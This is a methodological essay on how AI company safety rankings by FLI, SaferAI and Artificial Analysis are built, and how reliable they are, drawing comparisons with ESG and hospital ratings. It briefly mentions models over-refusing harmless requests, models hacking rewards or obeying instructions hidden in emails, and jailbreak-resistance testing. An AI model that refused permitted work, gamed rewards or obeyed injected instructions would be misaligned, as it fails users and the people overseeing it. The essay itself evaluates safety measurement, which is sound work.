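Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is also too small to mean much, because it depends on how SaferAI weights its four dimensions. Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment (27% to 20%), and Meta scored higher on the other three. Google DeepMind would be ahead if risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI would likewise disappear if risk governance counted for less than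 about 19%.

A single judgement can affect a company's overall score as much as the weights do. On a criterion that counts for 5% of SaferAI's total, raising a company's mark by one step, from 50% to 75%, adds 1.25 points to that score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about such steps.

Meta has also overtaken Google DeepMind within SaferAI's own ratings. The news site Semafor reports that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024. Meta has improved its written policy since then, but its score may also have risen partly because SaferAI stopped grading research papers and model cards.

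G42's third place, with 24%, is harder to interpret because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. SaferAI may have advised G42 to adopt the practices that SaferAI's criteria reward, which would have given G42 an advantage even if every grade is fair. Neither AI Lab Watch nor FLI grades G42, so there is no second score to compare. Readers can check the published quotations behind its grades, or leave G42 out, which doesn't change any other company's score.

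### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have had the same problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade firms on environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. One agency could place a firm in the top tenth while another rated it below average. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

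Berg and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement:

- *Scope*: the agencies cover different subjects. One includes lobbying, for example, and another doesn't.
- *Measurement*: they assess the same subject with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by how many employees leave, another by how many sue.
- *Weights*: they attach different importance to the same subjects.

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weights, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. For every pair of agencies, they attributed to scope the part of the difference in scores that came from categories only one agency covered. They then applied identical weights to the shared categories and attributed the differences that remained there to measurement. They attributed the rest to weights. On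 average, measurement caused 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weights 6%.

The same three causes, scope, measurement and weighting, apply to AI scores. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch differ over Meta mainly because of scope. SaferAI and FLI's reviewers differ over Meta's framework mainly because of measurement, or perhaps because they weighted the same commitments differently. The ESG percentages don't apply to AI scores, since they varied a lot even among the ESG agencies. Scope caused 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, and measurement caused 79% of the disagreement between Moody's and Refinitiv. Five shared companies are too few to repeat the calculation for AI scores, especially since FLI's reviewers use no fixed weights within domains.

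Even if the ESG agencies had agreed on weights, most of their disagreement would have remained. This is useful to know because weights are an obvious thing to argue over.

Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*. An agency that rated a firm highly in one category tended to rate it highly in the others, and this tendency explained 15% of the variation in category scores. FLI's domain grades may rise and fall together partly for this reason. FLI could check this, because it knows which reviewer gave which grade.

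Credit ratings agree so well partly because they measure something clearly defined, the chance that a borrower defaults, and because financial reporting standards have had a century to develop. AI safety has neither advantage, so competent graders will probably keep disagreeing.

Combining several scores can reduce random error, but it can't remove errors that the raters share, and AI graders share a lot of their evidence. In *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, Berg, Koelbel and colleagues treated the differences between ESG ratings as random error and used some agencies' ratings to correct others. The estimated effect of ESG performance on stock returns typically doubled, and in simulations this correction worked better than a simple average. An average of SaferAI's and FLI's scores would also be hard to interpret, because one measures written commitments and the other a mixture of things.

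### Rounding and grade boundaries

Even a single organisation's scores for AI companies can look more precise than they are. FLI, for instance, appears to round scores down, and its letter grades depend heavily on that choice. The table shows what the July 2026 grades would be if FLI rounded to the nearest grade instead.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
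| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If FLI didn't round scores down, six of the nine grades would change. The best company would have a B-, and only one company would fail instead of three. Rounding down is normal, and FLI's scores and grades from July 2025 and December 2025 fit the same rule, so its rounding hasn't become harsher. But the result that "nobody got better than a C+" depends partly on that rule. FLI's web version gives numerical values only for whole letters, so it doesn't show how a C+ differs from a B-.

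Rounding can also make a small change look more important than a larger one. FLI gave OpenAI a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, while Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 and got no arrow because its score didn't cross a grade boundary. OpenAI's small overall change hides larger ones in individual categories. Its grades fell for Risk Assessment, Governance and Information Sharing, and rose for Current Harms and Existential Safety.

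Ranks can also mislead when scores are close together. In December 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other. Meta was sixth, but only 0.07 points behind xAI in fourth. By July 2026, Meta had gained 0.22 points and moved up two places, while Z.ai had lost 0.24 and was still fifth. The top three have been more stable. They finished in the same order in each of the last three editions, with at least 0.23 points between any two of them.

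### How much do reviewers disagree?

FLI says its panel stayed largely the same between December and July, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, and Robert Trager joined the six who stayed. If the two who left had graded half a point more generously than those six, Trager had graded like the six, and everyone had graded every domain, the average score would have fallen by 0.125 even if no company had changed. That is four times the drop in OpenAI's score. Anthropic's score hardly moved, so a general shift of that size probably didn't happen, but a much smaller one would be enough to explain OpenAI's lower grade.

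One reviewer's choice between neighbouring grades can matter too. If n reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by s points, the company's overall score rises by

s / (6n)

because the domain is one of six. Going from an F to a D- is worth 0.7 points. Even if all seven reviewers graded the domain, one reviewer who made that change would add about 0.017 to the overall score. Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01, so a single D- in place of an F could have reversed their order. An average of their published letter grades already reverses it, because rounding down hides more of Z.ai's score than of Alibaba's.

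FLI keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers made such close calls or how much they disagreed. An average of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, a C and an F.

The *standard error*, the usual measure of how uncertain an average is, equals the typical spread of the grades divided by the square root of the number of reviewers. If five reviewers typically differ from their average by 0.6 points, or two grade steps, a domain grade has a standard error of about 0.27, the same as OpenAI's overall lead over Google DeepMind. Averaging six domains, as FLI does, cancels some of this error, but less of it if the same reviewers are harsh in every domain.

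Reviewers can disagree a lot about companies' grades and still rank the companies the same way. If one reviewer gives OpenAI a B and Google DeepMind a C, and another gives them a C and a D, the two disagree by a full grade about each company but agree that OpenAI is better. The reliability of a ranking therefore depends on how much the *difference* between two companies' grades varies across reviewers, and only FLI has the information to calculate that.

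FLI could publish this without naming any reviewers. It could recalculate the ranking with one reviewer left out at a time and report which companies change places. To measure change over time, it could compare only the grades that the six people who served on both panels gave in the five domains whose indicators stayed the same. With so few reviewers, readers might guess who gave a particular grade, but they could learn much less about individual reviewers from a range of ranks for each company.

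SaferAI's scores don't show how much graders disagree either. Two researchers checked the first grader's work, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but people who have already seen a grade are likely to be influenced by it. To measure the disagreement, a second person would have to score some of the frameworks without seeing the first scores.

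### How to test a ranking

A ranking is robust if it holds under other choices its makers could reasonably have made. *Sensitivity analysis* tests this by recalculating the ranking many times, with different weights or aggregation rules, or with certain indicators or reviewers left out. A company's *rank interval* is the range between its best and worst rank in these recalculations.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind on an index of how well 135 countries govern AI. The index gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the involvement of civil society. The auditors combined seven ways of putting indicators on a common scale with three sets of weights and two aggregation rules to make 42 versions, then added five methods that use only ranks, for a total of 47.

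The top and bottom of the ranking were especially robust, but some countries in the middle moved a long way:

| Country | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

South Africa's published rank of 77th is near the worst end of its interval, so a headline using that rank would be much too precise and probably unfair. A headline using China's published rank would err in the other direction, because that rank is near the best end.

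The choice of aggregation rule had one of the largest effects, and geometric averages changed the ranking a great deal, particularly with equal weights. Weights mattered more here than in the ESG study, probably because a split of 60, 30 and 10 is so far from equal. Single indicators mattered much less. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved the 135 countries by a combined total of only 34 places. The treatment of missing data had little effect on most countries, but it moved Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda by ten places or more.

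The published intervals leave out some of the toughest tests. They come from 15 of the versions, all of which use ordinary averages, and they exclude each country's single best and worst rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that these choices make the intervals easier to interpret and keep them consistent with the index's own assumptions. But the intervals are too narrow for a reader who doesn't accept those assumptions, such as one who thinks good policies shouldn't make up for a weak civil society.

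Outsiders can run part of this test on FLI's letter grades. Whatever weights above zero the six domains are given, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay in the first three places and Mistral stays last. Meta and Alibaba could each be anywhere from fourth to sixth, Z.ai from fifth to seventh, xAI from fifth to eighth, and DeepSeek seventh or eighth. As with the countries, the uncertain ranks are mostly in the middle.

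A milder test removes one domain at a time and averages the other five letter grades. Only removing Current Harms reverses the order of any two developers, and it moves xAI from seventh place to fifth. xAI's low rank therefore depends a good deal on its F in that domain.

These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if every letter grade were right. They don't account for disagreement among reviewers, or for the possibility that Alibaba did risk assessments it never published. FLI could account for this uncertainty by recalculating the ranking thousands of times with slightly different weights, a different selection of reviewers, and different plausible values for missing evidence. It could then report the range that contains 90% of each company's ranks.

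It should also report how often each company ranks above the next one across the recalculations, because two companies with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily equally good. A change that lowers one company's rank may also lower the other's, so one could rank higher in every recalculation even though their intervals overlap.

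## How much evidence is enough to justify an overall score?

People who score hospitals and countries also have gaps in their data, and some give no score when the data falls below a set minimum. The US government's rule for hospitals is among the most detailed.

### Minimum-data rules for hospitals and countries

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the US government's main health insurance programmes, gives hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the rating combines 52 measures in five groups. Mortality, safety of care, readmission and patient experience count for 22% each, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. A hospital gets stars only if it has results on at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety of care. In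 2026, 3,203 hospitals met this minimum and 1,366 did not.

A hospital can get an overall rating from CMS with as few as nine results out of 52. If it has no results in a group, CMS divides that group's weight among the others. A hospital with results only on mortality, readmission and timely care would therefore get a full rating from groups that normally carry 56% of the weight.

CMS has a good reason to be lenient. Small hospitals often treat too few patients with a given condition to produce a reliable result, and a stricter rule would leave more of them without a star rating. CMS also points out that hospitals generally can't choose which measures to report, so they can't easily raise their ratings by hiding bad results.

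Gaps in reporting still distorted the early ratings. *Associations between hospital characteristics, measure reporting* (DeLancey, Softcheck and Chung, 2017) found that high ratings went more often to specialty hospitals and to "critical access" hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Both types were exempt from some of the reporting. *Hospitals that report more measures have lower star ratings, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes an analysis of 3,692 hospitals in which those that reported an average of 22 measures often had more stars than those that reported 43.

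Since 2021, CMS has compared each hospital only with others that have enough results in the same number of measure groups. Gettel, Bagshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Calculation of Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings*, found that this changed the ratings of 585 out of 3,076 hospitals, or 19%. The change mostly helped hospitals with fuller records, since 493 of the 517 that gained a star had enough results in all five groups. The study didn't test whether the new ratings were more accurate, and several of the researchers work on the ratings for CMS.

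The same solution would work badly for AI companies. If the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compared companies that skipped its survey only with each other, Alibaba Cloud would come first in its group and could advertise the fact.

A minimum also creates a sharp boundary, so a hospital can gain or lose a rating even if its care stays the same. In 2026, 89 hospitals gained a rating because CMS added one mortality measure, and 12 lost theirs because it had retired two other measures.

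The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, has a stricter rule for its yearly ranking of economies by innovation. According to an encyclopedia article on the *Global Innovation Index*, an economy needed data on at least 35 indicators of innovation inputs and 15 of outputs in 2025, as well as scores for at least two subdivisions of each main section. The minimum was 50 of 78 indicators, or 64%, almost the same as the European Commission's rule of thumb. That year, 139 economies met the requirements. The 2026 edition also ranks 139 economies, now on 79 indicators, according to WAM's *China ranks 10th in WIPO Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026).

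The minimum for each section is more useful than the minimum for the total, because an economy can't make up for an almost empty section with plenty of data elsewhere. But missing data can still move an economy up or down the ranking even when it meets the minimum. The country brief *Kyrgyzstan ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) warns that data availability affects comparisons between years. The statistical audit in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) calls statistical soundness "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a sound index, since indicators can fit together well without measuring what drives innovation.

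### Why no fixed percentage is enough

Suppose a grader counts gaps as zero. Each company's score is then the lowest it could be, and the missing results could raise it by up to their weight times the length of the scale. A lower-ranked company might therefore deserve to be ahead as soon as

missing weight × length of the scale > difference between the two scores

In FLI's July 2026 index, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. The difference of 0.27 is about 6% of the 4.3-point scale. If evidence is missing for more than 6% of the weight in Google DeepMind's score, nobody can be certain that OpenAI is ahead.

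Even if a grader averages the available results, the order of Google DeepMind and OpenAI becomes uncertain once about 6% of the results are missing for both. Google DeepMind's missing results could be better than its average, and OpenAI's could be worse.

The limit is different for every pair of companies:

| Companies | Difference in score | Largest share the lower company can have missing |
|---|---|---|
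| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 8.8% |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 6.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 16.0% |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 10.2% |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Anthropic and Mistral | 2.33 | 54.2% |

A rule that required 65% coverage would allow 35% to be missing, which is stricter than necessary for putting Anthropic above Mistral and far too lenient for every other pair in the table. The table's figures are worst cases, so a grader with good reasons for narrower limits on the missing results can accept larger gaps. But 6% isn't much, because if every indicator in FLI's Risk Assessment domain had equal weight, the two that are empty for all nine companies would already make up 5.6% of the overall score.

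A coverage percentage also doesn't show which evidence is missing. With equal weights, the indicator on dangerous-capability tests would count for 2.8% of FLI's total. A company could have no such tests and still reach 97% coverage, even though people worried about biological weapons would consider them the most important item on the list.

Even complete data may not be enough to justify an overall score. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings*, recalculated the star ratings of 3,339 hospitals 10,000 times, using different but reasonable ways to scale, group and weight the measures. On average, 52% of the hospitals got a different number of stars. The figure was also 52% for hospitals with enough results in all five groups of measures.

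### Six conditions for an overall score

It makes more sense to ask what the evidence can support than how much of it there is. An overall score should meet these conditions, although some uses need only weaker versions of them:

- The publisher states what readers may conclude from the score.
- Every company has evidence in each domain that is essential to this conclusion.
- One outside party runs a shared core of tests on the versions of the models that companies have released.
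- Somebody independent verifies company-supplied evidence, or the publisher scores it separately.
- The order of the companies stays the same under reasonable limits on missing results and reasonable changes to the weights.
- The score has an expiry date.

The stated use of an overall score should be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. "This index measures responsible AI" is too vague. Anyone with access to the models can check the claim that "the higher-ranked company's current model refuses more requests for help with cyberattacks."

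The publisher should also find out what readers conclude from the score. CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2023) records that some of the experts and patients on the panel thought people would expect a five-star hospital to do well in every group of measures. This expectation is often wrong. *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice* found that, for a given measure in the 2019 ratings, an average of 16% of five-star hospitals scored in the bottom quarter and 12% of one-star hospitals scored in the top quarter.

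A domain is *essential* if a failure in it would make the stated conclusion false, however well the company did elsewhere. The publisher should name these domains before looking at the results. The hospital rule is weak here because it requires results on either mortality or safety of care, not both. As a result, 844 of the 3,203 hospitals with stars have results on fewer than three safety measures. The National Quality Forum, a US organisation that evaluates healthcare quality measures, recommended at a summit on the ratings that CMS consider making five stars depend on whether a hospital reports in each domain, particularly safety and mortality.

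An AI score that accepted either benchmark results or dangerous-capability tests would have the same weakness. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral would qualify on benchmark results alone, although FLI found no public evidence that any of them had tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

One result per domain is too few, because a single test can be unusually easy or go wrong, as BBQ seems to have done for Gemini. CMS's minimum of three is a sensible starting point, though no calculation shows that three is the right number.

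*The shared core* makes companies comparable. One tester has to run it for every company, because success rates depend so much on the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards. The tester also has to use released versions, because a company could otherwise submit a specially tuned model, as Meta did with Llama 4. The core can be small, as long as it includes every essential domain that outsiders can test. For something that can't be benchmarked, such as a whistleblowing policy, the same reader can apply the same questions to every company's policy.

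To test the condition on company-supplied evidence, the publisher can calculate the scores with and without the unverified evidence. If the companies stay in the same order, their honesty matters little for the ranking. If the order changes, the publisher should show readers both versions.

For *the order of the companies*, the difficult part is deciding which weights are reasonable. *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights* (Pollock, Ubl and colleagues, 2025) tried 100,000 sets of random weights on 2,700 American hospitals. Only 61.8% of the five-star hospitals were in the top tenth in at least half of the simulations. Of all the hospitals, 47.7% reached the top tenth at least once, so someone who tried enough weights could make nearly half of them look excellent.

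Random weights are a harsh test because many sets would give a trivial measure more weight than deaths. Barclay and colleagues instead varied the weights around the official ones, which is fairer if readers accept those as a starting point. AI safety has no accepted weights to start from. A publisher could ask several kinds of readers, such as security officials, parents and business customers, to set weights before they see any results, and then test the ranking across the range of their answers. It could place one company above another only if that company is ahead in at least 95% of the recalculations. The 95% threshold is a convention, so the publisher should also give the actual percentage for each pair.

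*The expiry date* depends on what the score measures. CMS updates its ratings once a year with data from the previous 12 months, which is reasonable for hospitals, but AI companies replace their best models much more often. A test result should expire when the company replaces the model or changes its safeguards, and a grade for a policy should expire when it rewrites the policy. A maximum of six months would suit leading developers, and FLI already publishes scores about that often.

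### What each use needs

Ranking companies, judging whether one is safe enough, and tracking change need different versions of these conditions.

| Condition | Ranking companies | Judging whether a company is safe enough | Tracking change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | What the ranking compares | A threshold, with reasons for it | Which practice or behaviour may have changed |
| Essential domains | Evidence for every ranked company | Evidence in all of them, and a pass in each | Evidence in the same domains both times |
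| Outside tests | The same tests for every company | Thorough tests of this company | The same tests, run the same way both times |
| Company-supplied evidence | Verified or scored separately | Verified | Scored separately, if nobody can verify it |
| Gaps and weights | The order survives | The lowest plausible score passes | The change is larger than the likely error |
| Expiry | When a ranked company's evidence becomes outdated | When the model, its safeguards or its use changes | Old scores remain useful as dated records |

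Judging safety is the most demanding use of an overall score, because the threshold has to correspond to something outside the index, such as an acceptable chance that a determined attacker gets past the safeguards. An average of 3.0 on a school grading scale doesn't correspond to any such standard.

Someone judging a single company doesn't need results for its competitors. For example, a hospital could make a sound decision about buying an AI system based on a thorough outside test of that one system, used the way the hospital's doctors would use it.

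Tracking change is in some ways the least demanding use of a score. Even a company's own figures can show that its model has got worse, provided the company didn't change the test or start choosing which results to publish.

### Applying the conditions to the FLI index

The Future of Life Institute describes its index as an assessment of how responsibly leading companies develop and deploy advanced AI. This conclusion about conduct is clear enough to support a ranking, but it isn't a claim that any company or model is safe, and the index includes no threshold for safety.

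The index does worse on essential domains. It has no evidence for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral in Risk Assessment, a domain that any judgement about catastrophic risk requires. FLI quotes a reviewer who called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and acknowledges that benchmarks miss much of the damage AI may do to education and mental health, and by concentrating power.

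FLI's index has a shared core, because outsiders tested models from eight of the nine companies on the same four benchmarks. But that core is a small part of the index. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators in Current Harms equally, the benchmarks would account for only 7.4% of the overall score. Most of the rest comes from company documents and survey answers that FLI can't verify.

The order of the companies partly survives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the first three places whatever weights the domains have. The table shows what happens to the other six, with Google DeepMind for comparison, if FLI leaves Risk Assessment open for the three companies that have no evidence there:

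| Company | Published score | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.87 to about 1.59 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.47 to about 1.19 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.33 to about 1.05 |

None of the three could score as high as Google DeepMind, so these gaps don't affect the top three, but the order below them could change. Mistral is last under any domain weights, yet it could be ahead of Z.ai if it has excellent risk assessments that it never published. That is very unlikely, but Mistral's score can't establish the claim in FLI's summary that it "scored dead last on safety".

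A narrower claim about Mistral has better support. Its model came last of eight on all four outside benchmarks, though BBQ may explain part of its low result on one of them. The benchmarks were the same for every company, and the results don't depend on what Mistral chose to disclose.

The evidence about models is also out of date. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and used benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while Gray Swan's December tracker covers Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The grades for company structure and whistleblowing may still be accurate, but readers have to check because FLI doesn't say how long either kind of evidence stays valid.

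The July index therefore supports ranking the top three companies above the other six for the safety practices they documented up to June 2026. The order within the top three is plausible, but it relies on unverified evidence. The index can't show that any company is safe enough. It can reveal large changes, such as xAI's fall, but not small ones like OpenAI's loss of 0.03 points.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

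A newer index avoids almost all missing results by measuring much less. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index uses the same five evaluations for every model. Four are public, and the fifth is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

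The evaluations contain harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests on the same subjects that it should answer. The overall score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives the first share more weight.

This index easily meets the condition on shared tests, and it needs no survey answers or company documents. Coverage measures only how much of the chosen list has results, so a model can reach 100% even though this list is short. Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everybody condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and the abuse of children. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It also left deception and harmful use of tools by AI agents for later versions.

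The index mainly measures refusals, so its name is too broad. A model could do very well on it and still hack its rewards or obey instructions hidden in an email. The index also grades models, not companies, so it doesn't cover whistleblowing, security or who can stop a release.

The risk of harmful answers and the refusal of harmless requests can be hard to combine fairly in one score. Fortress, the Scale AI benchmark that Artificial Analysis adapted for one of its five evaluations, reports them separately. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and refused 21.8% of harmless requests. OpenAI's o1 had a higher risk score, 21.69, but refused only 5.2% of harmless requests. If both measures are reversed so that higher is better, a weighted average puts Claude ahead only when avoiding risk counts for more than about 69% of the total. A grader could defend a weight of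 60%, which puts o1 ahead, or 80%, which puts Claude ahead.

Artificial Analysis also tests open and closed models differently. It sends requests to closed models through their developers' services, which may include safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. It runs open models on its own computers without these classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker who downloads an open model and doesn't install them.

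Scoring open models without a filter is the right choice for judging misuse, but it can rank models in the wrong order for a business. Suppose an open model refuses 80% of harmful requests and an added filter catches three quarters of the rest, so together they stop 95%. If a closed model and its filter stop 90%, the index would rank the closed model higher, 90 to 80, even though the open model with its filter would protect the business better. Artificial Analysis says it wants to help users choose models for their own purposes, so it should publish a second result for open models with a standard filter installed.

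Companies that make AI models also influenced what the index covers. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks behind it, and Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Their involvement is a reason not to treat the five evaluations as a neutral definition of safety. The conflict of interest is still much smaller than when a company grades itself, because Artificial Analysis runs the tests.

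The index is a good basis for comparing how current models handle requests for help with widely condemned harms, but it doesn't justify a claim about which developer is safest.

### What to publish when the conditions fail

A publisher without enough evidence for an overall score doesn't have to publish nothing.

"Not rated" is the simplest alternative to an overall score. CMS uses it for 30% of hospitals, and people still find its ratings useful. It suits a company with no evidence in an essential domain, as long as the publisher gives the reason, such as "no public risk assessment", so that readers aren't too reassured by the missing score.

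*Tiers* are suitable when the evidence can distinguish groups of companies but not companies with similar scores. Barclay and colleagues concluded that the difference between hospitals with four or five stars and those with one or two is probably real, but that readers shouldn't assume a one-star difference is. Under their alternative methods, 79% of the hospitals with four or five stars still had at least four.

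Even with tiers, a hospital close to a boundary can easily cross it. When Barclay and colleagues changed only the weights, the average hospital moved by 2.6 percentiles, but a quarter of hospitals got a different number of stars. A publisher should therefore put the boundaries where the scores are far apart. In FLI's July index, the widest gap between neighbouring scores is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta, so that is the natural place to divide the companies.

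*Score ranges* show the uncertainty directly. They are already normal practice in WIPO's well-known index, where the brief for Kyrgyzstan gives a confidence interval beside the country's rank of 96th. Ranges work best for officials and researchers. A journalist may quote only the middle of the range or, worse, the top.

*Domain grades alone* avoid the argument over how much weight each kind of safety deserves. A member of CMS's panel suggested a similar display for hospitals, in which a five-star hospital could be green in most groups and red in safety. But readers can still calculate an average themselves. Averaging FLI's six grades takes about a minute, and a newspaper that did this would probably leave out the caveats. A domain with no evidence also still needs to be marked "not rated", just as an overall score would.

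Separate scores for safety and disclosure are probably the best choice for AI companies, because so many of the gaps in the evidence come from companies that decided not to publish. The disclosure score correctly counts silence as zero. The safety score uses only evidence about what companies and their models do, and is given as a range or "not rated" where there is too little evidence. Mistral would then get a very low disclosure score, last place on the outside benchmarks and "not rated" for risk assessment, which would be more informative than an overall F.

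FLI couldn't separate safety from disclosure just by moving its Information Sharing domain to its own column, because its other domains also mix the two. It would have to separate them within each domain.

### Do strict rules reward silence?

If a publisher won't score a company without enough evidence about it, a company that expects an F can avoid it by disclosing nothing, while a more open competitor gets a public D. FLI's practice of giving an F for missing evidence at least avoids this problem.

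The objection that requiring a minimum amount of evidence encourages companies to withhold information is serious. CMS can leave a hospital unrated without creating this incentive because it requires hospitals in its programmes to collect the data. AI companies can mostly choose what to disclose, so a publisher that adopted CMS's minimum without being able to require data would lack the more important part of the system.

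CMS's newest rule has a similar problem even with compulsory reporting. Since 2026, a hospital in the bottom quarter for safety can get no more than four stars, but only if it has results on at least three safety measures. This cap affected just 15 hospitals. From 2027, such hospitals will lose a star unless they already have only one star. CMS estimated from 2024 data that this change would have affected 459 of 2,847 hospitals, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. A hospital with only two safety results, both terrible, escapes the penalty. Some of CMS's experts supported this kind of exemption because they didn't want to punish hospitals on too little information. The exemption does limited harm because hospitals can't easily choose to have two results instead of three, but an AI company could make that choice.

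But raters can penalize silence without giving an F for missing evidence. A disclosure score does this openly, and printing it beside the words "not rated" keeps readers from taking them as neutral. The shared core of outside tests also limits what a company gains by staying silent, because companies can refuse to answer a survey but can't easily hide the behaviour of a product they sell to the public.

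The rule can also be stricter about good grades than about bad ones. Suppose a company needs 70 out of 100 to pass, and 20% of the weight is missing. If its known results contribute 75 points, it passes even if the missing results are all zero. If they contribute 40, it fails, because full marks on everything missing would bring it only to 60. If they contribute 60, its score could be anywhere from 60 to 80, and the publisher should say that the company has not shown that it passes. A company that doesn't disclose information can then miss out on a good grade, but it can't avoid a bad one that the available evidence already justifies.

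A buyer or regulator can refuse to deal with any company that hasn't shown that it passes. For example, a hospital can decline to use an AI system on patients without proving that the system is dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as with a new medicine, without treating a missing test as a failed one.

Companies could still benefit from withholding some results. A company might run a dangerous-capability test, get an alarming result and decide that a poor disclosure score is better than publishing it. If outsiders can't repeat the test because it needs unreleased versions of the model or specialist laboratories, no scoring rule will reveal the result. A law requiring companies to run specified tests and report the results to someone independent would do more to solve this problem than any change to the grades.
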